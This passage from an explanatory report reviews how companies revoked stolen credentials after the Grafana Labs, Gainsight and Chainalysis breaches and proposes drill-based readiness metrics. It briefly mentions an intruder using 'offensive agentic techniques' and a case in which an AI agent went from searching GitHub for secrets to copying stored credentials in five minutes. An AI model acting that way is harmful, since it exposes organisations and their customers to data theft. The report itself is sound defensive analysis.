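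On May 11, 2026, malicious code ran on the build servers of Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, and leaked credentials. The company replaced every credential it believed the code had exposed. It said it missed one because staff had wrongly judged a GitHub workflow to be unaffected. Three days later, attackers used the missed credential to copy all of the company's repositories, then demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay.

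Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes a second, broader response after the first missed a credential. The company suspended all its GitHub applications, including those with no sign of misuse, within about three and a half hours of confirming the break-in. It would probably have caught the missed credential the first time if it had replaced every credential the compromised machines could reach, rather than only those it knew from logs the attackers had taken.

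### Shared revocation signals

Services can also warn each other automatically. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains common login standards, approved the final version of its Shared Signals Framework in September 2025. It works roughly as follows:

1. A company's identity provider decides that an employee's session is unsafe, for example because the session cookie has appeared in stolen data.
2. The identity provider sends a signed message to each service that has subscribed. The message names the employee and the event, such as a revoked session.
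3. Each service checks the signature, finds the matching account and decides what to do. It might end the employee's sessions and require a new login.

This can cut off access at many services within seconds, but only at those that support the standard and have subscribed. Each service also chooses how to respond. One might close the employee's browser sessions but leave an OAuth grant or API key working, so a delivered signal doesn't prove that access has ended. A company can check by sending a signal about a test account, then trying the account's old session, token and key separately.

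The standard events also mostly concern a single user, session or device, so they don't fit a case like Drift well, where one vendor lost tokens for hundreds of customers at several services. Even with a suitable event, Salesloft would have had to know which tokens were at risk, and at first it thought only the Salesforce ones were. A false signal could lock out many employees, so services may hesitate to act automatically on a message from an outside vendor.

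### Gainsight: the same kind of attack three months later

On November 19, 2025, Salesforce announced that attackers might have reached customers' data through applications from Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships. In its advisory, quoted in Dissent's *Threat actors have reportedly launched yet another campaign* (2025), Salesforce said it had revoked all the applications' active access and refresh tokens when it detected the activity.

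TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* links the Gainsight attack to secrets stolen in the Drift campaign. Mandiant found no evidence of an active attacker in the logs of Gainsight's main product. This is weak evidence that Gainsight's systems were secure, because Gainsight had told customers its logs were of little use for analyzing the suspicious activity. FINRA reports that Gainsight did identify compromised customer tokens.

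Salesforce and other companies had learned some of the lessons of Drift. Salesforce noticed calls from addresses that weren't on an approved list (Krempges, 2025, *Salesforce - Gainsight Connected App Incident FAQ*). Within about a week, Google, HubSpot, Zendesk and the call-recording service Gong had also disabled their connections without waiting for proof of misuse.

Detection was still slow. FINRA dates the unauthorized access from October 23, but Help Net Security's *Gainsight breach* reports that Salesforce's published indicators begin on November 8. Depending on which date is right, the attackers had 27 or 11 days before the revocation. They used a program called "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", a name Google had published in August. An alert for that name would have taken almost no effort to set up and could have caught them the first time they used it.

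Help Net Security also reports some of the suspicious activity as late as November 23, four days after the revocation. These may have been failed attempts to use revoked tokens, but a customer would need to check its logs to be sure.

Old keys were the least resolved problem. Gainsight waited until December 4 to disable connections to Amazon storage that used keys from before 2025. It gave customers until February 13, 2026, almost three months after Salesforce's announcement, to replace old keys for many other services. Gainsight had already recommended replacing keys, and a sudden cut-off would have disrupted customers' work. But any stolen key that a customer hadn't replaced could have remained usable in the meantime.

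In January 2026, Gainsight's Salesforce connections began to expire after 30 days. Salesforce removed the limit after the two companies established that Gainsight's software already replaced its refresh token regularly. Replacing the token can make an old stolen copy useless, but doesn't help against an intruder who can take each new token from the vendor's server. The 30-day limit would at least have forced a new authorization.

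### The cost of an emergency cut-off

Chainalysis traces cryptocurrency payments for more than 1,500 customers, including police forces, banks and exchanges. On October 30, 2026, Chainalysis (2026) disclosed that an intruder using "offensive agentic techniques" had entered its systems. At that point, the company had found no evidence that the intruder had accessed credentials or session tokens.

Five days later, Chainalysis announced that the attack had exposed password hashes and live tokens for all its users. A password hash is a scrambled password that an attacker can sometimes unscramble. The company also reported that an attacker had intercepted some customers' passwords, and that someone appeared to have entered some customers' accounts on its transaction-monitoring service. According to Martin (2026), in *Chainalysis warns all users hit in cyber breach involving ‘agentic’ techniques*,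 the company had not said whether the same attacker or methods were behind all three.

| Service | Offline | Restored | Approximate outage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor, for investigations | November 2 | November 7 | 5 days |
| Data Solutions | November 2 | November 10 | 8 days |
| Transaction monitoring and address screening | November 4 | November 7 | 3 days |

The restoration dates come from EconoTimes' *Chainalysis Customers Face New Steps as Data Solutions Returns* (2026). Customers use transaction monitoring to spot money laundering. Martin notes that Chainalysis did not explain how customers were checking payments during the outage. An exchange without a second provider would have had to delay payments, check them by hand or accept more risk.

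Chainalysis also emailed some customers to reset their passwords, but about 40 minutes later it took its login page offline, so they could no longer do so. The Hacker News' *Chainalysis Breach Exposes All Users' Credentials, Forces Shutdown of Key Services* (2026) reports that the company still encouraged those customers to change the same password anywhere else they used it. A separate reset page that stayed online while the main products were down would have helped, if the company could keep the intruder out of it.

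The shutdown may still have been the right decision. Chainalysis had detected abnormal activity, and tokens that were still valid could have given the intruder access without a password. Revoking every token might have allowed a shorter outage, but only if the intruder could no longer steal the replacements. Before letting customers back in, Chainalysis required a list of trusted network addresses, which would make a token stolen later harder to use from any other address.

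Like Fireworks' early notices, the October statement turned out to be incomplete. A customer who replaced its API keys on October 30 would have disabled any stolen copies five days sooner, but would have needed to replace the keys again later because the intruder might still have had access.

Cutting off Gainsight also disrupted its customers, who lost their Salesforce connection for about three weeks. Some of Gainsight's other connections did not return until late December. When Google disabled Gainsight's OAuth clients, people could no longer log in to Gainsight through Google, and Gainsight had to help customers set up another login method. A company planning a cut-off should therefore check whether employees also use the connection to log in.

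### Measuring readiness

**Time to detect** runs from the first misuse until someone recognizes it. **Time to revoke** runs from then until the last exposed credential stops working. Published timelines allow rough comparisons.

| Case | Time to detect | Time to revoke | Who raised the alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloudflare's Salesforce account | About 11 days | The vendor had revoked the tokens three days earlier; Cloudflare finished replacing exposed ones by August 29 | Salesforce and Salesloft |
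| Grafana's missed credential | 49 hours | 11 hours for known credentials, 39 hours for the last one | The attackers, through a ransom demand |
| Gainsight's Salesforce connection | Up to 11 or 27 days | Promptly for Salesforce tokens, about three months for some old keys | Salesforce |

None of the affected companies in these cases first learned of the misuse from its own monitoring. Real incidents are too rare to measure detection reliably, and averages leave out thefts that nobody notices. A company can get better figures by having a tester use a valid credential from an unusual network and recording how long it takes someone to respond.

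Target times for detecting misuse and cutting off access should reflect how quickly attackers work. The Hacker News cites a case from Microsoft in which an AI agent went from searching GitHub for secrets to copying data from a cloud store of credentials in five minutes. No on-call team can reliably respond faster than that, so the most valuable credentials need limits that take effect automatically. A target of an hour may be reasonable for credentials that give only limited access.

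**Share revoked** comes from a drill. The team chooses a vendor or machine, pretends that an attacker has taken everything on it, and calculates

share revoked = credentials confirmed to fail ÷ credentials exposed.

The drill organizer should prepare the list of exposed credentials independently of the responders. If the responders are scored against their own list, the score won't reflect any credential they overlook, such as the one Grafana missed.

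Even when a team revokes most credentials quickly, a thief may still be able to reach many resources. In the earlier example of 54 reachable resources, suppose a drill exposes 10 credentials and the team revokes nine within an hour. The share is 90%, but if the remaining credential opens the 40 repositories, and one of them still contains a working key to the 12 storage buckets, a thief can reach 52 of the 54 resources. The company should report the number of resources still reachable next to the percentage, along with the longest time taken to revoke any credential.
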